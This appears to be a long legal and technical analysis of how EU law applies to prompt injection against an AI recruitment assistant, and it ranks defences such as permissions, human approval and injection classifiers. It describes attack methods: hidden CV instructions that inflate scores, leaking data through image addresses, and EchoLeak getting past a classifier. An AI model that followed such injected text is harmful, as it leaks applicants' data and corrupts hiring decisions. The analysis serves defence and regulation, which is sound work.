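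Google's Chrome browser uses a second model to check its agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that this "User Alignment Critic" compares each proposed action with the user's request and can veto it. It sees only data about the action, not the web page, so text on an attacker's page cannot reach it directly. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for a task. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) suggests that recruiters could have the agent scan public profiles and create candidate files in their applicant database. Like the recruitment assistant, this agent would read strangers' text, but it stops for a person's approval before sending a mass email.

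OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off features such as Agent Mode, so that injected instructions have fewer ways to send data out. Developers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can restrict its internet access to listed domains. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* warns that some network features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. OpenAI offers those features outside its standard warranties.

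Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, scans incoming content, screens each action and asks the user to confirm some risky ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives an attack success rate below 0.08% in internal tests that combine known techniques. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* had reported a rate of about 1% against an attacker with 100 attempts per test environment, and called that a meaningful risk. Even with the lower figure, Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent in work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information.

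The recruitment assistant's provider can connect Prompt Shields to its product, but Chrome's critic comes only with Chrome. On Schmitz's reading, a tool that a developer keeps for its own products is not available to others. The critic's design is published, though, so a competent provider could build its own version.

### Ranking the defences

| Defence | Evidence that it works | Availability | Likely level |
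|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | They hold whatever the model does, unless the software has bugs | Standard in databases and email systems; network limits in Codex | Generally accepted rule |
| A person approves each outgoing message | Stops theft if the person reads carefully; tired people may not | Outlook; Chrome for sensitive actions | State of the art, close to a generally accepted rule |
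| Blocking known leak routes, such as images and links | Reliable for the routes it covers | Microsoft's products and Lockdown Mode; easy to build | State of the art |
| Separating the part that reads from the part that acts | Strong against theft, weak against inflated scores | Published designs; a related check in Chrome | State of the art |
| A model trained to resist injection | Low attack rates for the best models, with large gaps between models | Several developers sell access | State of the art |
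| A capable language model as a guard | Caught 90% of a fixed set of attacks on contracts, with no false alarms | Any provider can build one | Probably state of the art, pending adaptive tests |
| Marking the CV as untrusted text | Stops many simple attacks; adaptive attackers nearly always win | Part of Prompt Shields; almost free to build | Generally accepted as an extra layer only |
| Small injection classifiers | Adaptive attackers beat most of those tested; some raise many false alarms | Prompt Shields, Model Armor and others | Doubtful, except as an extra layer |
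| Full tracking of data flows | Stopped nearly all attacks in several tests, but many ordinary tasks failed | Mostly research systems | State of science and technology |
| A model that reliably separates instructions from data | None | None | Research goal, below any legal level |

A provider would find it hardest to justify omitting measures at the lowest legal level. For example, a provider whose assistant can open every record in the database while reading a stranger's CV has ignored the principle of least privilege, which security engineers have accepted for decades.

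Small classifiers are the most doubtful entry. Many companies sell and use them, which would raise their rating under TeleTrusT's method, but adaptive attackers get past most of them, so their practical suitability seems far from assured. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Such an attack may contain no suspicious phrase for a classifier to recognise.

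The ranking of data-flow tracking is also open to challenge. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends the technique to organisations, which an inspector could cite as a sign that it is no longer just research. However, Microsoft still listed its own version, FIDES, under research in July 2025, and similar systems failed at many routine tasks in independent tests. The technique fits better at the highest level until a provider can buy or build a version that can handle its product's tasks.

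The AI Act's phrase "generally acknowledged" could also exclude some of the middle entries, most likely the use of a capable language model as a guard.

### A version that only scores CVs

The simplest assistant receives one CV and a job description, then returns a score with reasons. It has no tools and no access to other records. The main threat is an applicant who hides text in their CV to raise their score and take an interview slot from a better-qualified candidate.

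The provider can give the model only the text that a person would see on the page, assess each CV separately, mark each one as untrusted and choose a model that resists injection. The best evidence on marking in recruitment comes from Roy and colleagues' audit of November 2026. They put instructions at the top, middle or end of synthetic CVs and compared an unprotected prompt with four protected ones. One protected prompt only warned the model to treat the CV as evidence. The other three combined this warning with boundary markers around the CV, a special character in place of its spaces, or encoding of the whole text.

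Separating the CV from the instructions could reduce compliance with hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%. The effect depended heavily on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, a plain warning stopped every attack in the test, but Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed hidden instructions even when the special character separated every word. A provider that switched models without retesting could lose most of its protection and not notice.

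Zhang and colleagues' figures for real CVs suggest that about 70 in every 100,000 would contain hidden instructions. At 96% compliance, the instructions would work in about 67 of those CVs, and at 6%, in about four. The true number could be higher, because Roy and colleagues tested no adaptive attackers and more applicants would try the trick if they heard that it worked.

Assessing CVs separately also keeps their order from affecting the result. When Roy and colleagues showed models two CVs together, all four models picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second.

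Replacing the overall score with a finding on each qualification is a less certain improvement. A recruiter can check these findings more easily, but the models often got them wrong even without an attack. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from each CV, the models noticed that evidence was missing in 26% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. By contrast, the overall score fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs with every model. A provider that made this change for security could therefore lose accuracy, which Article 15 also requires.

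The remaining risk is that an attack occasionally inflates a score. Recruiters can catch many of these cases by reading the original CVs of shortlisted applicants, provided they don't rely on the assistant's reasons, which an attack can also falsify. Deployment would probably satisfy the duty if the provider tests the exact combination of model and prompt it sells and instructs employers to read those CVs before rejecting everyone else.

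### A version that also reads confidential records

Suppose the assistant can also look up interview notes and other applicants' records but has no email tool. A doctored CV could make it search those records and include what it finds in its answer. The answer goes to a recruiter who is allowed to see the notes, so this may seem harmless.

The answer itself can leak the data, however. Microsoft describes an attack in which the model adds an image to its answer and writes stolen data into the image's web address. As soon as the answer appears, the user's browser requests the image from the attacker's server, without anyone clicking. Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot leak files. A recruiter might also copy the assistant's reasons into a reply to the applicant without noticing that they contain someone else's notes.

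Permissions can prevent most of this. Ordinary software can check which application is open and release only that applicant's records, and only for as long as the task takes. A CV written to steal data could then expose little except notes about the applicant who sent it. The provider can also display answers as plain text without images or live links, and block the assistant from connecting to outside addresses. If a recruiter wants to compare candidates, ordinary software can show the finished scores side by side, so the model that reads one applicant's CV never needs the notes on the others.

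A provider might prefer to keep broad access and rely on a highly resistant model. If each doctored CV had a 0.08% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker would need about 870 of them for an even chance of stealing something. A single employer would probably notice that many strange applications, so an attacker could spread them across hundreds of employers that use the same product. The 0.08% figure comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the company advises against this kind of use. That advice may be extra caution for a general-purpose agent. Even so, the recruitment assistant's provider would have to prove that its narrower product is safer, while limiting permissions would give a more certain result with less work.

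With these limits in place, the remaining risk is mainly the inflated score, plus software faults and the occasional careless reply. The duty therefore suggests that the provider can sell the assistant but should not give the model free access to the database. Article 32 of the GDPR already requires the employer to consider these limits.

### A version that also sends email unsupervised

The most powerful version can also email anyone, so a doctored CV could make it send the interview notes to an attacker or send every applicant a fraudulent link.

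Outlook and Chrome require a person's approval for at least some of these emails. In its default setting for many users, however, Claude in Chrome acts without asking unless automatic screening decides that an action needs approval. A provider could cite this as evidence that approval is not a general requirement. But Anthropic advises users to keep the product away from sensitive work accounts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also advises its users not to tell an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed", which is close to a full description of what this assistant does.

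Writing restrictions into the prompt would not be enough. Roy and colleagues tested this with requests from users who had no authority to waive a qualification. Without permission rules, the models complied 65% of the time. Rules in the prompt reduced this to about 6%, and marking the user's text reduced it to about 1%. They conclude that the application itself must enforce permissions for actions with consequences.

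Most recruitment email is routine, so the provider can redesign the assistant without making recruiters write everything themselves. Ordinary software can choose a fixed template, take the address from the application form, and fill in the name and date, so that nothing the language model writes leaves the company automatically. For unusual messages, the model can draft the text, and a recruiter can check all of it and the recipient before sending. A recruiter should also approve any rejection that depends on a score, partly because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

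After this redesign, the assistant could no longer email the interview notes to a stranger on its own, though a manipulated score could still produce an undeserved invitation and a recruiter could still approve a bad draft. The duty points to redesign because the original version omits cheap, familiar and effective measures, and a better injection filter would not make up for their absence. The provider could instead try to keep unsupervised email by building full data-flow tracking. The middle *Kalkar* level would not require such tracking, and the provider would need strong evidence that it worked for its own product.

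### When the best measures leave a serious risk

A provider that has adopted every available measure could argue that the law cannot require protections that nobody can build. An authority could reply that a product should stay off the market if nobody can make it safe enough.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*) analyses such cases with a test from safety regulation, which requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this test, the law forbids intolerable risks and largely ignores trivial ones. Teichmann places high-risk AI between the two, where a company may run a risk only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

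Both the provider and the authority could cite Teichmann's article. He writes that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures cannot make its risk acceptable. But in an example about an AI system that balances an electricity grid, he suggests that a provider might argue that a risk with no known solution is acceptable until one emerges.

The stricter statement fits Article 9(5) better because the Article separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. That requirement would add nothing if every unavoidable risk were acceptable. Meeting the state of the art therefore does not excuse a provider whose product remains too dangerous.

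ALARP is still useful for deciding what is too dangerous. Replacing the assistant's free-form emails with templates sacrifices little and prevents the worst harm, so keeping them would leave the risk higher than is reasonably practicable. Eliminating the risk of inflated scores would mean giving up the language model and most of the product's value, to prevent perhaps a handful of inflated scores in 100,000. A recruiter can also correct those scores. The same error rate might be unacceptable in a system that assesses asylum applications, where a manipulated document could help to send someone back to danger. If no available measure could prevent that, the duty would bar the authority's system from relying on the model's assessment.

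One objection to Teichmann's approach is that the AI Act never mentions gross disproportion. He points to Article 9(4), which refers to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, but that phrase reads more naturally as a balance among the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy and security, than as one between safety and cost. Another objection is that the approach is unfair, because the provider saves the money while the applicants bear the risk. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical limits for harm to fundamental rights and that weighing such harm takes political and ethical judgement.

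The Act arguably needs some limit of this kind, because removing the model is always technically feasible and a duty that ignored cost would always require it. Proportionality is therefore hard to avoid, but the comparison should include what applicants could lose as well as what the provider would spend. Teichmann also expects the acceptable level of risk to fall as protection improves, so a provider could not rely on one favourable assessment for years.

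Ludvigsen is more willing to give up language models. He argues that security engineers should understand every component of a system, which they cannot do with a language model, and that even 99% accuracy is too low for security systems that handle thousands of queries a second. His remedies include surrounding the model with other systems and, in some situations, not using one at all. He adds that doing without a model may be cheaper when it would need heavy supervision by software and people.

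His standard is meant for security infrastructure and would be too strict for recruitment. The AI Act allows language models to assess applicants, and a recruiter reads hundreds of CVs a week rather than thousands a second. His argument is more convincing for individual functions. A language model adds almost nothing to an email confirming receipt of an application, so the provider can send that email without one and still use the model to judge whether an applicant's experience is relevant.

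Others worry that restrictions make systems less useful for small gains. Restrictions can prevent a system from completing some tasks, and Microsoft lists delays, false alarms, greater complexity and continuing expense among the drawbacks of layered defences. It also describes access to company data as a "fundamental trade-off", since the documents that make an assistant useful can also carry an attack. Real attacks on CV screening are rare and mostly crude. Roy and colleagues note that human screening does not guarantee fairness either, citing field studies that found discrimination in the United States and India.

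These are good arguments against banning language models from recruitment or requiring research systems that barely work. They are much weaker against requiring narrow permissions, which would burden recruiters little. OpenAI defends its riskier features partly by saying that users should be able to decide whether to accept the risk, especially with their own private data. Applicants can't make that choice, because the employer decides which system reads the notes from their interviews.

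Restricting the assistant is harder to justify when it has to act on what an applicant writes, such as a proposed interview time. The provider can let the model choose among free calendar slots without letting it read other entries or invite anyone else. An injected instruction could then cause the model to book the wrong hour, but an employer can reasonably accept that risk.

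## Does a successful attack show a breach of duty, and who is liable?

A successful prompt injection does not by itself show that a company broke its security duty. But under the GDPR, the company has to prove its security was appropriate, and it cannot escape liability just because a stranger carried out the attack. If the recruitment assistant leaked interview notes, applicants would probably sue the employer first, although the employer may know the least about how the assistant works.

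### The Bulgarian tax authority case

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), it was the first judgment specifically on that subject. In July 2019, the media revealed that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax authority and published personal data. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail or kidnap her.

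In a case referred by a Bulgarian court, the Court of Justice held that the leak was not enough to show that the authority's security had been inadequate. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, which means managing the risk of a leak rather than eliminating it. The GDPR also lets companies show that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if they had to prevent every leak.

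However, the judgment also places the burden of proof on the controller, even when an individual sues for damages. The national court must first identify the risks and how likely and serious they were, then decide whether the controller's measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. It must examine how the controller applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, not just what the controller intended. Written policies alone would therefore not be enough, which partly answers Waldman's worry about paper compliance. The court also may not treat an expert's report as automatically settling the matter.

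After an outside attack, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. It can do this by showing that no failure of its own caused the damage. For prompt injection, some omissions therefore carry a much greater risk of liability than others. An employer without an injection filter might be able to show that the attacker would have beaten any filter on the market. It could hardly make the same argument if it had failed to restrict the assistant's permissions, because an assistant that can open only one applicant's records cannot leak everyone else's.

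Fear of future misuse can count as damage, but the national court must check that the fear is well founded. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Bulgarian claimant should receive anything. If 5,000 applicants each claimed as much as she did, their claims would total about €2.5 million.

### Records that would help the employer

After a leak, an employer would need evidence on each point the court has to examine.

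| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| A dated risk assessment that covers prompt injection | The employer considered how likely and how serious a leak was |
| A comparison of available defences, with reasons for rejecting any | The choice took account of the state of the art and cost |
| The permissions in force on the day of the attack | The employer applied the measures it had planned |
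| Adaptive test results for the version in use | The measures worked in practice |
| Logs of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls | How the leak happened, and whether a missing measure would have stopped it |

David C recommends keeping logs, which may include everything the model receives and produces. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. These logs contain a lot of applicants' personal data, so the employer must protect them too and delete them when it no longer needs them.

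Records can also help the applicants, for example if the employer's risk assessment listed the assistant's access to every applicant's file as a risk and nobody restricted that access.

The company that sells the assistant will hold much of this evidence. If that company hosts the assistant, it is a processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires it to give the employer the information needed to demonstrate compliance. An employer that runs the software on its own computers has to secure a right to the same information in the purchase contract.

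### The new Product Liability Directive

Claimants could also consider a product liability claim, which does not require them to prove carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability rules to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. The old directive still applies to earlier products. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under Recital 13, as summarised in DataGuidance's legal news item *EU*.

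But the directive would do little for the applicants. It compensates people only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Leaking interview notes does not destroy them, and the directive does not cover lost job opportunities. An applicant who lost an interview to someone with a doctored CV would have to rely on national law or find a separate GDPR breach, and would struggle to prove that she would otherwise have got the job. The AI Act gives her no right to compensation either, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

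The directive matters more for consumer products. Suppose a personal assistant reads someone's email, and a hidden instruction makes it delete their family photos. The owner could claim compensation if the assistant was *defective*, meaning it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. An attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

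The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its injection tests. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

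The presumption based on broken safety rules could help claimants get compensation for a breach of the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, at least where an attack on a high-risk system causes a type of damage the directive lists. But neither that duty nor the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements apply before December 2027, so in the directive's first year claimants would have to rely on other safety rules or on the remaining presumptions.

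### A known weakness without a cure

Manufacturers have a defence if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence will rarely work for prompt injection, because it depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. Researchers have written about the attack since 2022, and the NCSC has warned publicly that it may never be fully fixed. If a manufacturer cited this warning to show that the problem could not be solved, the warning would also be evidence that the defect was already known.

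In 1995, Germany's Federal Supreme Court took a similar view of the equivalent defence under the old directive, after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. Producers knew that reused glass bottles could have fine cracks. The court held that the defence does not cover a known danger, even if nobody can reliably prevent it.

A manufacturer could reply that the defect was the product's vulnerability to one particular attack, which nobody had seen before, rather than to prompt injection in general. If new wording were enough, the defence would nearly always succeed. The argument is stronger for a new kind of attack, such as the first to hide instructions in a file type that everyone had considered safe. Even then, the defence may not last long, because under the directive it also matters what people could discover while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, which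 includes the ability to supply updates. Member states may also exclude the defence, subject to conditions.

The manufacturer has a better chance of arguing that the product was not defective. Nobody is entitled to expect perfect safety, and a product is not defective just because a better one exists. An assistant that uses a model that resists attacks and asks for confirmation before deleting anything might provide the safety people are entitled to expect, even if a rare attack succeeds. One that lets any incoming email trigger permanent deletion probably would not.

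Warning users that language models make mistakes might not do much to protect a manufacturer from liability. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The case did not concern security, but a court could be similarly sceptical of a manufacturer that relied on a general warning.

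### Who answers for what

Responsibility for the recruitment assistant is divided between at least three companies, and each law divides it differently.

| Company | GDPR | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Usually a processor if it runs the model and receives the CVs | Liable for damage if the model is a defective component | Must agree to give the provider information and technical help |
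| Company selling the assistant | Processor if it hosts the assistant | Liable as manufacturer, including for components it integrates | Provider, responsible for Article 15 |
| Employer | Controller, with the burden of proof | Normally not liable | Deployer, with lighter duties |

An employer keeps its lighter duties under the AI Act only if it leaves the product largely as it is. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider of the high-risk system if it puts its own name on the assistant, substantially modifies it, or turns a general chatbot into a CV screener. Connecting the assistant to an email account could be a substantial modification if the original provider had not planned for it. The employer would then take over the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The original provider would still have to cooperate with the employer, unless it had clearly specified that its system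 must not be turned into a high-risk one.

As a deployer, the employer has duties under Article 26 besides following the instructions. It must assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor how the assistant works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the assistant presents a risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use. An employer that noticed strange tool calls in March and kept using the assistant until a leak in May would be in breach, even if the provider had designed the product well.

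Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage. That company can then try to recover money from the other liable companies under national law. A model developer has a defence if the problem came from the design of the finished product. In the case of the deleted photos, the developer could argue that the seller let a model known to be fallible delete files without confirmation. This argument will often be strong, because the seller chooses the model's permissions, but it is weaker if the developer promised more resistance to attacks than the model had.

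Contracts cannot limit an injured person's rights under the directive, but they can shift the cost between companies. A start-up that builds on a large developer's model will usually have to accept the developer's terms, and OpenAI already excludes some risky features from its standard warranties. A seller that uses an open model may also be left with the cost, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

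### When the model changes

The law firm CMS points out that a model provider's update can change a product's security assumptions overnight. Suppose the developer replaces the assistant's model on a Friday, the new version follows hidden instructions more often, and an attacker uses a doctored CV to steal interview notes on Monday.

The employer would still have to prove to the applicants that its security was appropriate. This would be much easier if its supplier had to announce model changes and repeat the injection tests before using a new version. Otherwise, the employer would have to explain why it had not prepared for a predictable change.

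In a product liability case, the company selling an assistant usually could not defend itself by saying the product was safe when sold. Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise later, unless the cause is a software update within their control. That includes another company's update if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A seller that builds on a model whose developer may change it at any time has arguably consented to those changes.

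Keeping the old model for as long as possible is also risky, because manufacturers can be liable for failing to supply updates needed to maintain safety, and newer models often resist prompt injection much better than older ones.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a substantially modified product counts as a new product, so the manufacturer has to meet the Act's requirements again. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, a law firm's summary, an update is not usually a substantial modification if it leaves the product's purpose unchanged and adds no new security risks. Even a security update can be one if it creates risks that the original assessment did not foresee, for example by altering data flows or adding an interface that outsiders can reach.

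### EchoLeak: a vulnerability or a property?

The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* bar "known exploitable vulnerabilities" but leave open whether a language model's tendency to follow injected instructions counts as one. The answer matters because following them can expose private data. The EchoLeak flaw, for example, let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot leak files.

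Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the email got past a Microsoft classifier meant to detect such attacks. Nobody had to click on anything. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

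In this case Microsoft treated a prompt injection like any other security flaw. But the fix closed only one route for data to leave Copilot, and did not guarantee that the model would never follow instructions in a stranger's email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of a pattern already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same problem wherever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

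Security specialists disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations*, a vendor's blog post, describes a dispute between Microsoft and a researcher, Russell. Microsoft counts a behaviour as a vulnerability only if it clearly violates a security boundary, while Russell is concerned about any behaviour that lets users push an AI system beyond its intended limits. David C calls prompt injection both a class of vulnerability and a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

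Article 3 of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This easily covers a model's tendency to follow injected instructions. However, a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, which depends on the whole product. If the recruitment assistant cannot open other applicants' records or send anything out, the model's tendency is not exploitable for stealing interview notes.

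The definition fits the score less well, because an applicant can exploit the same tendency in any product that lets a model judge CVs. The words "where applicable" and the reference to the manufacturer's risk assessment allow a milder reading than a ban on all known exploitable vulnerabilities. It would let a manufacturer sell a product with a small, documented risk to the score, but not one with a known, open route to confidential data. On this reading, EchoLeak became a known exploitable vulnerability once Microsoft could confirm the report it received in January 2025.

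Official guidance points towards the milder reading but does not settle the question. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidance does not require manufacturers to fix every known vulnerability as soon as they discover it, or in a set order. That helps with flaws that will eventually have a fix, but is of little help with those that may never have a complete one.

### Reporting an attack

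The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies. It covers severe security incidents and *actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Under the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission. EchoLeak would not have met this definition, because there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

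A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that one online form reaches the relevant national response teams and ENISA. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. CMS puts the maximum penalty for breaking the Act at €15 million or 2.5% of global annual turnover.

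Whether these rules apply to the recruitment assistant depends on how customers get it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance, the Act covers a browser extension but not a web application that customers only open in a browser, unless the application supports the functions of another product. Two companies could therefore sell nearly identical assistants and have different reporting duties.

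What counts as one vulnerability also affects the duty to report. According to Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers do not have to report a vulnerability if they already knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. If all prompt injection were a single vulnerability, a manufacturer that had seen one doctored CV succeed in August 2026 would never have to report another injection as an exploited vulnerability. The duty makes more sense if each route to harm counts as a separate vulnerability. The requirement for a final report also depends on this reading, because a manufacturer can close a particular route, but a corrective measure for prompt injection as a whole may never become available.

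If the weakness is in the model, the company selling the assistant must report it to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the company's own product. The company must still deal with the weakness, and it must tell the model's developer unless it can confirm that the developer already knows. All developers know that models can follow injected instructions, but they may not know about a new technique that works unusually well.

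A theft of interview notes could also trigger the GDPR's notification duty. The employer must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the theft, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The employer and the manufacturer may therefore describe the same attack to different authorities within days, before either knows exactly what happened.

### Court decisions so far

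As of early December 2026, a limited search had found no court ruling or regulator's fine holding a company responsible for inadequate protection against prompt injection. The search for fines was especially limited, so some may exist.

One American court has punished an attacker. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that a man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a court filing, in white 3-point type, telling any AI system that read it to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and withdrew his right to file electronically. The method is the same as in a doctored CV. The decision does not address how well a court's own software should resist it.

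In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over attacks by its agents and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A judgment in the lawsuit could clarify how much control a developer must keep over an agent, even when nobody has injected instructions into it.

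Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether American negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm others. Under Learned Hand's formula, a company would not be negligent if it had taken every precaution that cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, so the injured person would bear the loss. The EU's product liability rules can place that loss on the manufacturer, but only if the product was defective and the damage is one of the few types the directive covers.
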